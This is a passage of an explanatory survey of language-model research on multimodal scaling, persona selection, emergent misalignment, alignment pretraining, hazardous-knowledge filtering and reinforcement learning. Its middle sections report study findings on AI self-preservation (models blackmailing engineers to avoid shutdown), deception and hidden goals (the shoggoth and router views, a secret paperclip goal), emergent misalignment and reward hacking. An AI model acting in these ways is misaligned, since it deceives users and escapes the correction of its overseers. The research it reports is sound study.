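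V-JEPA 2 trained on 22 million samples, including more than a million hours of video. With the encoder frozen and a small classifier added, it identified 77.3 per cent of the actions in a test that depends on recognising motion. When predicting what a person in a kitchen video would do next, it scored 39.7 per cent for including the right action among its five best guesses, which was 44 per cent better than the previous best model. Increasing the training data from 2 million to 22 million videos raised the average score on six recognition tests by only 1.0 point, while increasing the model's size from 300 million to a billion weights raised it by 1.5.

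### Whether different kinds of data help or compete

Training one network on several kinds of data could help if the data share useful patterns, or hurt if they compete for the same weights. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models, with up to 4 billion active weights each, on text and images together. The models took image patches as input but produced only text.

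The scaling law for text also fitted these models. For every tenfold increase in compute, the average loss fell by about 11 per cent, almost exactly the rate reported for GPT-3. The loss fell by about 13 per cent on image captions, 10 per cent on documents that mix text with images, and 9 per cent on plain text. Models that processed image patches directly did about as well as models with a separate image encoder, and they trained faster and used less memory.

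Shukor and colleagues also gave some models eight alternative sub-networks, called experts, in each layer and let the model learn which one should process each token. Many experts in the first and last layers came to specialise in either text or images, while those in the middle layers handled more of both. Learning the assignment worked better than fixing separate experts for text and images in advance, which suggests that the two share some useful processing. Models with experts also beat ordinary models, especially at small sizes. This would be expected if text and images compete for limited weights, but the models with experts also had more weights in total.

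Shukor and colleagues also compared training from scratch with starting from a language model already trained on over 2 trillion tokens of text. The models trained from scratch caught up on image captions within 100 billion tokens, but could need up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and documents mixing text and images.

These results suggest that text and images can share a network without slowing the usual gains from scale, but they don't show that images make a model better at text. All four data mixtures in the main comparison included images, so there was no matching text-only model for comparison. Moshi's training included text-only updates, which suggests that different kinds of data compete, at least when developers add a new kind to a finished language model.

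### Why text teaches more per token

Finzi and colleagues used epiplexity, their measure of learnable structure, to compare web text, chess games and CIFAR-5M, a collection of small images. Text had the most structure, followed by chess. The images contained the most information in total but the least structure, and over 99 per cent of their information was effectively random to the models.

The paper's main text gives the size of these datasets as 5 billion tokens, but a caption gives it as 1 billion. The larger figure fits the stated computing limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, because training the largest model, with 160 million weights, on 5 billion tokens and then running it on another 5 billion takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

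The images were greyscale, 32 pixels wide, and flattened into a single row with one token per pixel. This makes it hard for a model to detect shapes, so the result may reflect the raw-pixel format more than the pictures themselves. Finzi and colleagues therefore also used published scaling laws to estimate the structure in a trillion tokens at 10²⁵ operations, roughly the computing used to train a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model. Text again had the most structure and raw images the least.

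Their formula also gives the most structure that a model could extract from a dataset of D tokens with unlimited computing:

structure = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1 − β)

Here β and D₀ describe how quickly the loss falls as training data increases. Putting their coefficients into the formula gives these figures for a trillion tokens:

| Data | Structure, billions of bits | Irreducible loss, bits per token |
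|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 2.4 |
| Images, 32 × 32 codebook tokens | 14 | 4.8 |
| Video, 16 × 16 × 16 codebook tokens | 7 | 1.7 |
| Images, 32 × 32 raw pixels | 5 | 3.3 |

Using codebook tokens nearly triples the figure for images, probably because the codec removes some fine detail before the images reach the model. Video has less structure per token than images in codebook form, since each frame mostly repeats the one before. The text figure uses the coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. With the corrected coefficients, it falls to about 71 billion bits, still five times the best figure for images. The image and video scaling laws date from 2020 and come from low-resolution data, so the exact ratios are not very reliable.

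The gap probably exists because people leave out much of the unimportant detail when they write. "The glass fell off the table and broke" records an event in about ten tokens. Emu3's codec would use about 49,000 tokens for two seconds of video of the same event, and most of them would describe the room. Speech also takes many more tokens than text. Moshi's 7 million hours of audio come to about 2.5 trillion Mimi tokens, but a transcript would have at most about 100 billion, less than 5 per cent of the text its language model had already been trained on.

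### The case for learning from video

Yann LeCun, who also objects to generating text one token at a time, argues that AI should learn about the world mainly by observing it. *V-JEPA 2*, which he co-wrote, sets out the argument. People seem to build an internal model of the world from their senses and use it to predict what will happen and to plan. Video of the world is plentiful but recordings of robots acting are scarce, so a model could learn how things move from video, then learn what its own actions do from only a little robot data.

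The supply of video is large. A million hours at 24 frames a second, encoded at the rate of Emu3's codec, would be about 88 trillion tokens, over four times the text used to train JoyAI-LLM Flash.

Assran and colleagues tested the argument by freezing their video encoder and training a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The predictor estimates the representation of the next frame from the current scene and a possible movement. To plan, the robot evaluates many possible movements and chooses those whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. It could grasp and move objects in two laboratories that had supplied no training data, and it needed no reward. These were simple tasks, though, and the researchers provided pictures of the intermediate goals.

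Finzi and colleagues estimated that video has little structure for models that predict every pixel or token. This does not refute LeCun, because V-JEPA 2 leaves out much of what is unpredictable. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning. But V-JEPA 2 could answer questions about videos only after the researchers connected it to a language model, so it adds to what models learn from text rather than replacing it.

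*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) tested Google's video generators Veo 2 and Veo 3 by giving them an image and an instruction, then checking whether the eight-second video they produced solved the task. Veo 3 could handle tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for, such as outlining objects and finding a way through a maze. The paper compares this with how language models came to perform many tasks from a prompt alone.

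However, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before Veo receives it, and the researchers acknowledge that the solution to some tasks probably comes from that model. Veo's successes are evidence that video can teach general skills, but because Veo generates video by diffusion, they are not evidence that next-token prediction is the best way to learn those skills.

### What speech and video add to behaviour

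Video can teach a model how objects move and how actions affect them. Robots need this knowledge, and text describes it only roughly. Speech teaches a model how to take part in a conversation. Many voice assistants transcribe the user's words, pass the text to a language model, and read the answer aloud. The transcript leaves out emotion, accent and background sounds, and the process can take several seconds, while people usually reply in about 230 milliseconds. Moshi, a model that takes in and produces speech directly, has a delay of about 200 milliseconds in practice.

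Moshi also has no fixed turns. People talk over each other for 10 to 20 per cent of their speaking time, and they say things like "I see" without meaning to interrupt. Since Moshi processes both voices at every step, it can learn when to speak, but the training data has to contain overlapping speech. The researchers first separated the speakers in ordinary recordings, which gave them conversations with no overlap, so they then had to train Moshi on 2,000 hours of telephone calls in which each caller had a separate channel.

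Moshi also needed different instruction data, because conversations written for text assistants contained web addresses and long lists, which sound unnatural when spoken. Défossez and colleagues generated more than 20,000 hours of synthetic speech, with short turns and requests to speak angrily or like a pirate. Moshi's voice came from one actor who had recorded over 70 speaking styles. Moshi still depended on text for facts and reasoning. Défossez and colleagues report that models trained only on speech learn vocabulary and grammar but have little or no factual knowledge.

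## How the pretraining corpus shapes model behaviour

A text reflects its author's habits as well as facts about the world, and a model has to account for both to predict it. The essay *llms roleplay characters* gives the example of a moisturiser review that breaks off at "the difference is night and". The next word is easy to predict, but the sentences after it depend on whether the writer is a pleased customer, a paid promoter or someone being sarcastic.

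A model lowers its loss by inferring who is writing. Suppose British writers wrote half the pages containing "Water boils at" and continue with "100" in 95 per cent of cases, while Americans wrote the other half and do so in 20 per cent. Without other clues, the best estimate of the probability of "100" is 57.5 per cent, which gives a surprisal of 0.80 bits. If the page has already used the spelling "colour", which British writers use 19 times as often as Americans, the chance that the writer is British rises to 95 per cent. The probability of "100" then rises to 91 per cent, and its surprisal falls to 0.13 bits. Clues about a writer's expertise, mood or honesty can lower the loss in the same way.

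A base model can continue text in many voices. Developers can make it act as an assistant simply by formatting the input as a dialogue. One early method placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, so that a helpful answer became the most probable continuation.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea, which they credit to earlier writers, into a general account of AI assistants. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer.

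Documents that describe a behaviour can also teach a model to produce it. In a 2023 experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Assistants also sometimes behave like stock characters. When Anthropic's researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model filled in the goal of making paperclips. Dangerous AIs in stories often have this goal, and Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged it.

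Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that they can link to a concept. One study found a direction in this activity that separates assistant-like behaviour from other behaviour. The same direction already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Another study found that less than 1 per cent of features were specific to the post-trained model. However, Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

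### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models also behaved badly on unrelated subjects, producing text that expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour at odds with human values or the developer's intentions.

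The persona account explains it as an inference about character. Suppose a model gives a 99 per cent probability to the Assistant being honest and 1 per cent to its being malicious. An honest assistant would put a security flaw into code unasked once in 1,000 times, and a malicious one half the time. By the rules of probability, a single flawed answer then raises the chance of malice to 83 per cent. If the user had asked for flawed code, both characters would probably supply it, and the chance would stay near 1 per cent. (These figures are illustrative, and a gradient update changes a model far less than this.)

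In experiments, models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned. When researchers kept the same code but changed the user's prompts to request it, the trained models did not become broadly misaligned. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a similar contrast without changing any weights. The researchers put the same harmful text about sports in the prompt, either as demonstrations or as a document, then asked the model about other subjects. Human raters judged 26.3 per cent of the answers misaligned after the demonstrations and 1.3 per cent after the document. This fits the persona account, because a document in the prompt is weak evidence about the character who is answering.

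Some evidence also suggests that the harmful traits come from pretraining. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active in misaligned versions of the model and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. They could strengthen or weaken the misalignment by turning this feature up or down. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

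Later attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky and safe answers to the same 6,000 financial questions, in alternating phases. They tested the model on eight harmless questions, sampling 50 answers to each. Training on risky answers caused misalignment, which reproduced the original effect. About 40 safe examples then seemed to reverse it, and a second round of risky answers had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second round misaligned the model again.

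Fine-tuning may produce misaligned answers even without harmful training data. *Position* (2026) fine-tuned models on unusual but harmless preferences. Of the models' coherent answers, 5.9 per cent were classed as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5 per cent after training on scatological ones, compared with 4.0 per cent in an earlier study of insecure code. Odd tastes may also suggest a disreputable character, or the tests may misclassify some strange answers as malicious. The persona account could be compatible with the first explanation, but it did not obviously predict the result.

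Measurement is part of the difficulty. Most of these studies use another language model to score the answers, and count an answer as misaligned if its score falls below a chosen threshold. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. It also found that fine-tuning made every model's answers less coherent. Several groups have shown that narrow training can have broad effects, but a single misalignment rate is weak evidence that a model has adopted a malicious character.

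### Doubts about the persona account

This account is hard to test. Assistants have made very unhuman mistakes, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the network's limited ability to portray the Assistant, much as an author's ignorance can make a character say something false. This explanation is plausible, but if human-like behaviour supports the account and unhuman behaviour does not count against it, few observations could refute it.

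*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models with people in psychological experiments and found that post-training made models match human behaviour less well. In the Qwen family, newer base models matched it better than older ones, but post-training also reduced the match by more. The gap was widest in reasoning and psycholinguistics. Anthropic's short summary of the *persona selection model* describes human-like behaviour as the default result of training. The findings do not refute this account, since an assistant could still be a human-like character who reasons unusually well, but they show that "human-like" is a loose description of what post-training produces.

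The Assistant's character may not be the only source of an AI system's goals. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities and are unsure which is right. In the "operating system" view, the network only runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it. In the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask.

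The "router" view lies between these, and holds that training adds a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Suppose developers then train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to answer as Alice on most subjects and switch to Bob for the Olympics. Bob would be telling the truth, but the system as a whole would deceive the user, and studying either character would not reveal why.

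Some experiments count against two extreme views, that a model is a network pursuing its own goals behind a mask and that it is a pure simulator. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued them as part of a computer file. This looks like ordinary next-token prediction, whereas a network with hidden goals might be expected to show them outside the chat format. In another test, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip would decide its task, with heads giving it a harmless probability problem and tails a request to help poison a city's water. The user's message broke off just before the result, and the researchers had the model continue it. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of this test, the base model usually gave each outcome about an even chance.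 Later training had therefore changed the model's predictions outside the Assistant's own lines, where a pure simulator would still have treated the coin as fair.

Reinforcement learning gives another reason for doubt. Networks that started with random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples, so goal-directed behaviour can develop without personas. Marks and colleagues accept that much larger amounts of post-training could make their account less useful. They had not noticed this happening during 2025, though they had not measured it.

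### Adding and removing text about AI

If an assistant draws on characters in its corpus, text about AI systems should affect how it behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The models differed only in their training text about AI. For one model, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human intelligences. For another, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, about AI systems behaving badly, and for a third, they added similar documents about AI systems behaving well.

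Each question gave the models a scenario with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals. One group of questions came from articles, and the added documents described situations like those in this group. A second group came from textbooks, and no documents were written for it.

| Base model | Change to the training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
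|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 9.3% of pretraining data and 7.9% of midtraining data replaced | 31% | 22% |
| More misaligned AI | About 1% added | 51% | 40% |
| More aligned AI | About 1% added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and the improvement carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples cause harm is weaker. A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent only brought the model to about chance level, and the textbook score did not change. The filtering result is better evidence that ordinary text about AI has some harmful effect.

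All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model with more examples of aligned AI in its corpus. But the model with more examples of misaligned AI also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

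Adding about 500 million tokens of good examples at the very end of base-model training was nearly as effective as adding about ten times as many throughout. The misalignment rates after post-training were 15.2 and 13.2 per cent respectively. Adding the examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

These results come from small models answering short multiple-choice questions, and the post-training included no reinforcement learning. The better-behaved models also remained vulnerable to emergent misalignment.

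### Removing hazardous knowledge

The unfiltered model in these experiments came from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). *Deep Ignorance* used filtering for a different purpose, which was to release models whose weights anyone could download without giving users knowledge that might help them make biological weapons. Ordinary safeguards don't suit such models well because users can train the safeguards away, often within a few hundred updates.

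O'Brien and colleagues compiled a list of terms related to hazardous biology and flagged any document containing at least two of them. Their strictest filter removed all flagged documents, which were 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of the midtraining documents. A less strict version passed the flagged midtraining documents to a small classifier, which reduced the share removed at that stage to 4.96 per cent. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. The models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens in total.

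On the standard multiple-choice questions used to test for missing knowledge, always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, and their general abilities did not clearly decline.

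The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subjects. After 10,000 updates, these models still knew much less than the unfiltered one. For comparison, they tested circuit breaking, a form of later training that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking soon stopped working when the researchers trained the model further, even on unrelated Wikipedia articles.

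However, the filtered models could still use the answer when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing it. A search tool might therefore supply facts that had been filtered out of the corpus. Adding circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use such abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a prompt containing the answer. The tests measured related knowledge that is harmless in itself, so they do not show how much filtering would hinder someone trying to make a weapon.

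Removing knowledge from the corpus also takes it away from legitimate users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, 2026) instead proposes confining such knowledge to parts of the network that a developer can switch on or off.

### How much later training can override

Dispositions learned from the corpus can be much easier to change than knowledge. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Midtraining documents described AI dispatchers that either followed a charter of fairness rules or chose the cheapest crews. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the motives conflicted.

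The experiment on GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, used 190 million tokens of midtraining documents. A second version replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive.

| Motive in the midtraining documents | Followed it after ambiguous fine-tuning | Followed it with 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| The charter | 90% | 13% |
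| Profit | 92% | 46% |

Midtraining also only partly taught models rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. For two such rules, it raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model. The gains were smaller when the midtraining documents described the rules without examples of AI systems following them.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect as well. In a model with 26 billion weights, charter midtraining raised charter-following by 34 points when followed by supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew.

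Results from AI companies are mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up the work of Tice and colleagues and, according to Baines and colleagues' summary, found that the benefits tended to disappear during reasoning training, with no clear improvement on more realistic tests. Anthropic has reported more success. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier tests in which AI models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. A forum post, *teaching claude why*, quotes its finding that combining stories about well-behaved AI with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow could cut such misconduct by more than a factor of three. Baines and colleagues note that these effects could persist through reinforcement learning.

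In another experiment, Anthropic trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about their intended behaviour before fine-tuning them on examples of it. This worked better than fine-tuning alone, with either 1,250 or 80,000 examples. The documents and examples encouraged the same behaviour. Baines and colleagues also found that midtraining helped most when later training encouraged the same behaviour, so the results conflict less than they first appear to.

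Later training can also improve a model's behaviour broadly. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios improved OpenAI models on dozens of tests, including some on subjects the training didn't cover.

The corpus therefore seems to have a more lasting effect on a model's knowledge than on which motive guides its actions. In the dispatch experiment, 164 examples were enough to reverse a model's preference, while 305 million tokens of biology text did not fully restore the knowledge lost when O'Brien and colleagues filtered the corpus. These were different models and tests, but GLM-4.5-Air showed the same difference between knowledge and motive. After the conflicting examples had led it to favour profit, it could still recite the charter, and its answers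 in conversation still expressed a preference for following the rules.

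## How reinforcement learning updates a language model, and how much one reward teaches

Developers first used reinforcement learning on chat models to make their answers match people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores. This suits tasks with no single right answer, such as drafting a letter. But the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model trained on its scores for long enough can learn to exploit its mistakes. For mathematics and code, a program can instead check the final answer or run tests. According to *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), these verifiable rewards have produced strong results because they are reliable and the model cannot directly manipulate them.

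### From a reward to a gradient

In next-token prediction, the training software can calculate how a small change in any weight would alter the loss. It cannot do this with a set of unit tests, which only report a pass or a fail. Policy-gradient methods get round the problem by changing how likely the model is to make each attempt again. ("Policy" is the RL term for the rule that chooses actions, which here is the language model.)

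Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The average reward then equals the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, as *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Its slope with respect to the weights is:

slope of average reward = average over attempts of (reward × slope of log P(attempt))

P(attempt) is the probability that the model writes that exact text. The formula uses the reward but not the slope of the reward, so any grader that returns a reward works. The software samples some attempts, grades them, and averages the results to estimate the slope of the average reward. By the chain rule of probability, log P(attempt) is the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens. Each token therefore contributes the same kind of update as in next-token prediction, except that the update is multiplied by the reward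 and the model wrote the tokens itself.

With rewards of 0 and 1, this rule would reinforce successes and ignore failures. Most methods therefore replace the reward with the advantage, which is how much better an attempt did than expected. Subtracting the expected reward makes an update estimated from a small sample much less noisy. It leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to one and cannot all rise together.

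An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. The critic is usually about as large as the language model, which makes it expensive. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), drops the critic and compares several attempts at the same question:

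advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the two successful attempts more probable and the six failed ones less probable.

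| Successes out of eight | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The update pushes the model strongly towards a rare success and strongly away from a rare failure. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero). The model then learns nothing about the task from that group, although the attempts took just as much computing. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, therefore trains only on groups that contain both successes and failures.

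Partial credit can also create differences within a group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion weights to answer questions with a search tool. RL raised its average accuracy from 9 per cent to between 27 and 31 per cent, depending on the reward. The reward that gave credit only for exact answers did worst in all three repetitions, even though the test counted exact answers. The paper suggests that this reward left too little variation within groups, but it did not establish the cause.

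GRPO adds two safeguards against changing the model too fast. The first, clipping, limits how far a single batch of attempts can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token in a successful attempt that started at a probability of 0.10 gets no further push once it reaches 0.12. The second is a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model.

The same advantage applies to every token in an attempt, including sound steps in a failed solution and mistakes in a successful one. Over many attempts, helpful steps should appear more often among the successes, but this takes a lot of sampling when attempts are long. A critic could in principle judge each step. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that act in simulated homes and online shops. The researchers paused an agent partway through a task, sampled several possible actions,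 and continued the task repeatedly from each one to see which worked best. A PPO critic ranked the actions reasonably well near the end of a task but hardly better than chance far from it. When the researchers also trained the critic to predict eventual success, and credited each action with the change in that prediction, success rates rose by up to 4.1 percentage points.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known demonstration of verifiable rewards. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and applied GRPO without any supervised fine-tuning. It prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between set tags. DeepSeek gave equal weight to a reward for a correct answer, which it checked against a known result or by running code against tests, and a reward for using the tags. It did not score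 the reasoning itself. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models here because it had found that large-scale RL led models to exploit them.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 per cent.

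The answers also grew steadily longer, though no reward encouraged length. The model learned to use hundreds or thousands of tokens to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point it began using the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. Part of the improvement came from this extra computation on each question. When the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both accuracy and length jumped.

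The "Zero" in the name refers to the absence of worked examples in this stage of training. The base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in that training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The experiment shows that rewarding correct final answers is enough to strengthen long reasoning in a capable base model, but not that RL could produce that reasoning from scratch.

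R1-Zero was also a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To build the finished R1, DeepSeek alternated supervised fine-tuning with more RL, and added rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and keeping to one language.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), % | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval (obeying instructions), % | 46.6 | 83.3 |
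| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers to general requests), % | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero scored almost as high as R1 in mathematics, which its reward measured, but far below R1 on the other two tests. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of the second RL stage because longer training on them risked reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

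### Which tokens change

Although GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, the tokens do not get equal pushes. The output layer works as it does in next-token prediction, so the push on the score of a token that the model wrote is:

push = advantage × (1 − probability of the token)

In a successful attempt with an advantage of 1.73, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.99 gets a push of only 0.017, while one with a probability of 0.25 gets a push of 1.30. The update therefore mostly affects tokens where the model could easily have written something else.

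In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how common such tokens are. They collected over a million tokens of reasoning from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model and calculated the entropy, or expected surprisal, at each position. It was below 0.01 natural units for about half the tokens and above 0.672 for only a fifth. Low-entropy tokens mostly finished a word or a formula. High-entropy tokens, which the researchers call forking tokens, were often words like "however", "suppose" and "because", where the reasoning could go in different directions.

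They then trained models with DAPO, using either all tokens or only the 20 per cent with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Base model | All tokens | Highest-entropy 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training on only the other 80 per cent of tokens worked much worse. Ignoring those tokens did not hurt performance and helped the larger models, perhaps because it kept them trying different approaches for longer. The models trained on forking tokens also wrote longer answers, about 24 per cent longer for the 32B model, which may account for some of the gain.

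*What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a much smaller sample, 2,048 tokens from 32 mathematics prompts. The tenth of tokens with the highest entropy, where the model was least certain what came next, accounted for 70 per cent of the change that RL made to the model's predictions. The half with the highest entropy accounted for nearly all of it.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), a follow-up by researchers at Alibaba, compared a 32-billion-weight model's predictions before and after RL. The probabilities barely changed at more than 83 per cent of positions after DAPO, and at more than 98 per cent after a more cautious recipe. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions. To test whether the few changes mattered, the researchers replaced a small share of the base model's tokens with the RL model's choices as it wrote solutions. The more tokens they replaced, the closer its accuracy came to the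 RL model's. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the RL model's solutions wiped out the RL model's advantage.

But DAPO did not only change predictions at forks. It also changed many that the base model had been confident about. A token can also have high entropy without being useful, and *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found that failed attempts contained more high-entropy tokens than successful ones.

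A control experiment further weakens the case for forking tokens. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a random fifth of the tokens and kept 97.8 per cent of the accuracy they got from training on all of them. Since one advantage applies to the whole attempt, the tokens carry overlapping signals, and many different samples of them are enough for training. In a separate comparison, training only on high-entropy tokens matched the full method's average but scored 1.8 per cent on AIME, against 5.8 per cent for the full method. The random control could explain why Wang and colleagues lost nothing with their 8B model. It does not explain the gains in their larger models, since Li and colleagues did not run this control on larger models.

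### How many bits a reward carries

Surprisal gives a way to compare how much a model can learn from a reward and from a label. Suppose the correct answer is a single token, to which the model gives a probability p. If training supplies the answer, the model receives −log p bits. If the model has to guess and receives only a pass or a fail, the result carries at most:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

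At p = 0.01, the correct answer carries 6.64 bits. A pass carries the same amount, but only one guess in a hundred passes. The other 99 fail, and each fail carries only about 0.015 bits because it was predictable. The average is 0.08 bits per guess. The last column below gives the chance that a GRPO group of eight attempts contains both a pass and a fail, which it needs to produce an update.

| Pass rate | Bits from the correct answer | Most bits from a pass or fail | Groups of eight that produce an update |
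|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.47 | 57% |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.81 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 8% |

A pass-or-fail reward provides the most information when the model succeeds about half the time, so developers look for tasks of medium difficulty. At very low pass rates, it provides almost none. An untrained model with Instella-MoE's vocabulary would guess the next token correctly about once in 128,896 tries. Seeing the correct token would give the model about 17 bits of information, while a pass-or-fail reward would give it about 0.00014 bits on average, so learning a language by RL alone would be impractical.

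A personal blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, compared supervised learning with RL in 60 small training runs on memorising a random number. It predicted that as the list of possible numbers grew, RL would need more attempts, while supervised learning would need about the same number of examples. The reported results matched this prediction. However, this is the least favourable kind of task for RL, because a random number has no structure to make one guess better than another.

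### Ord's estimate

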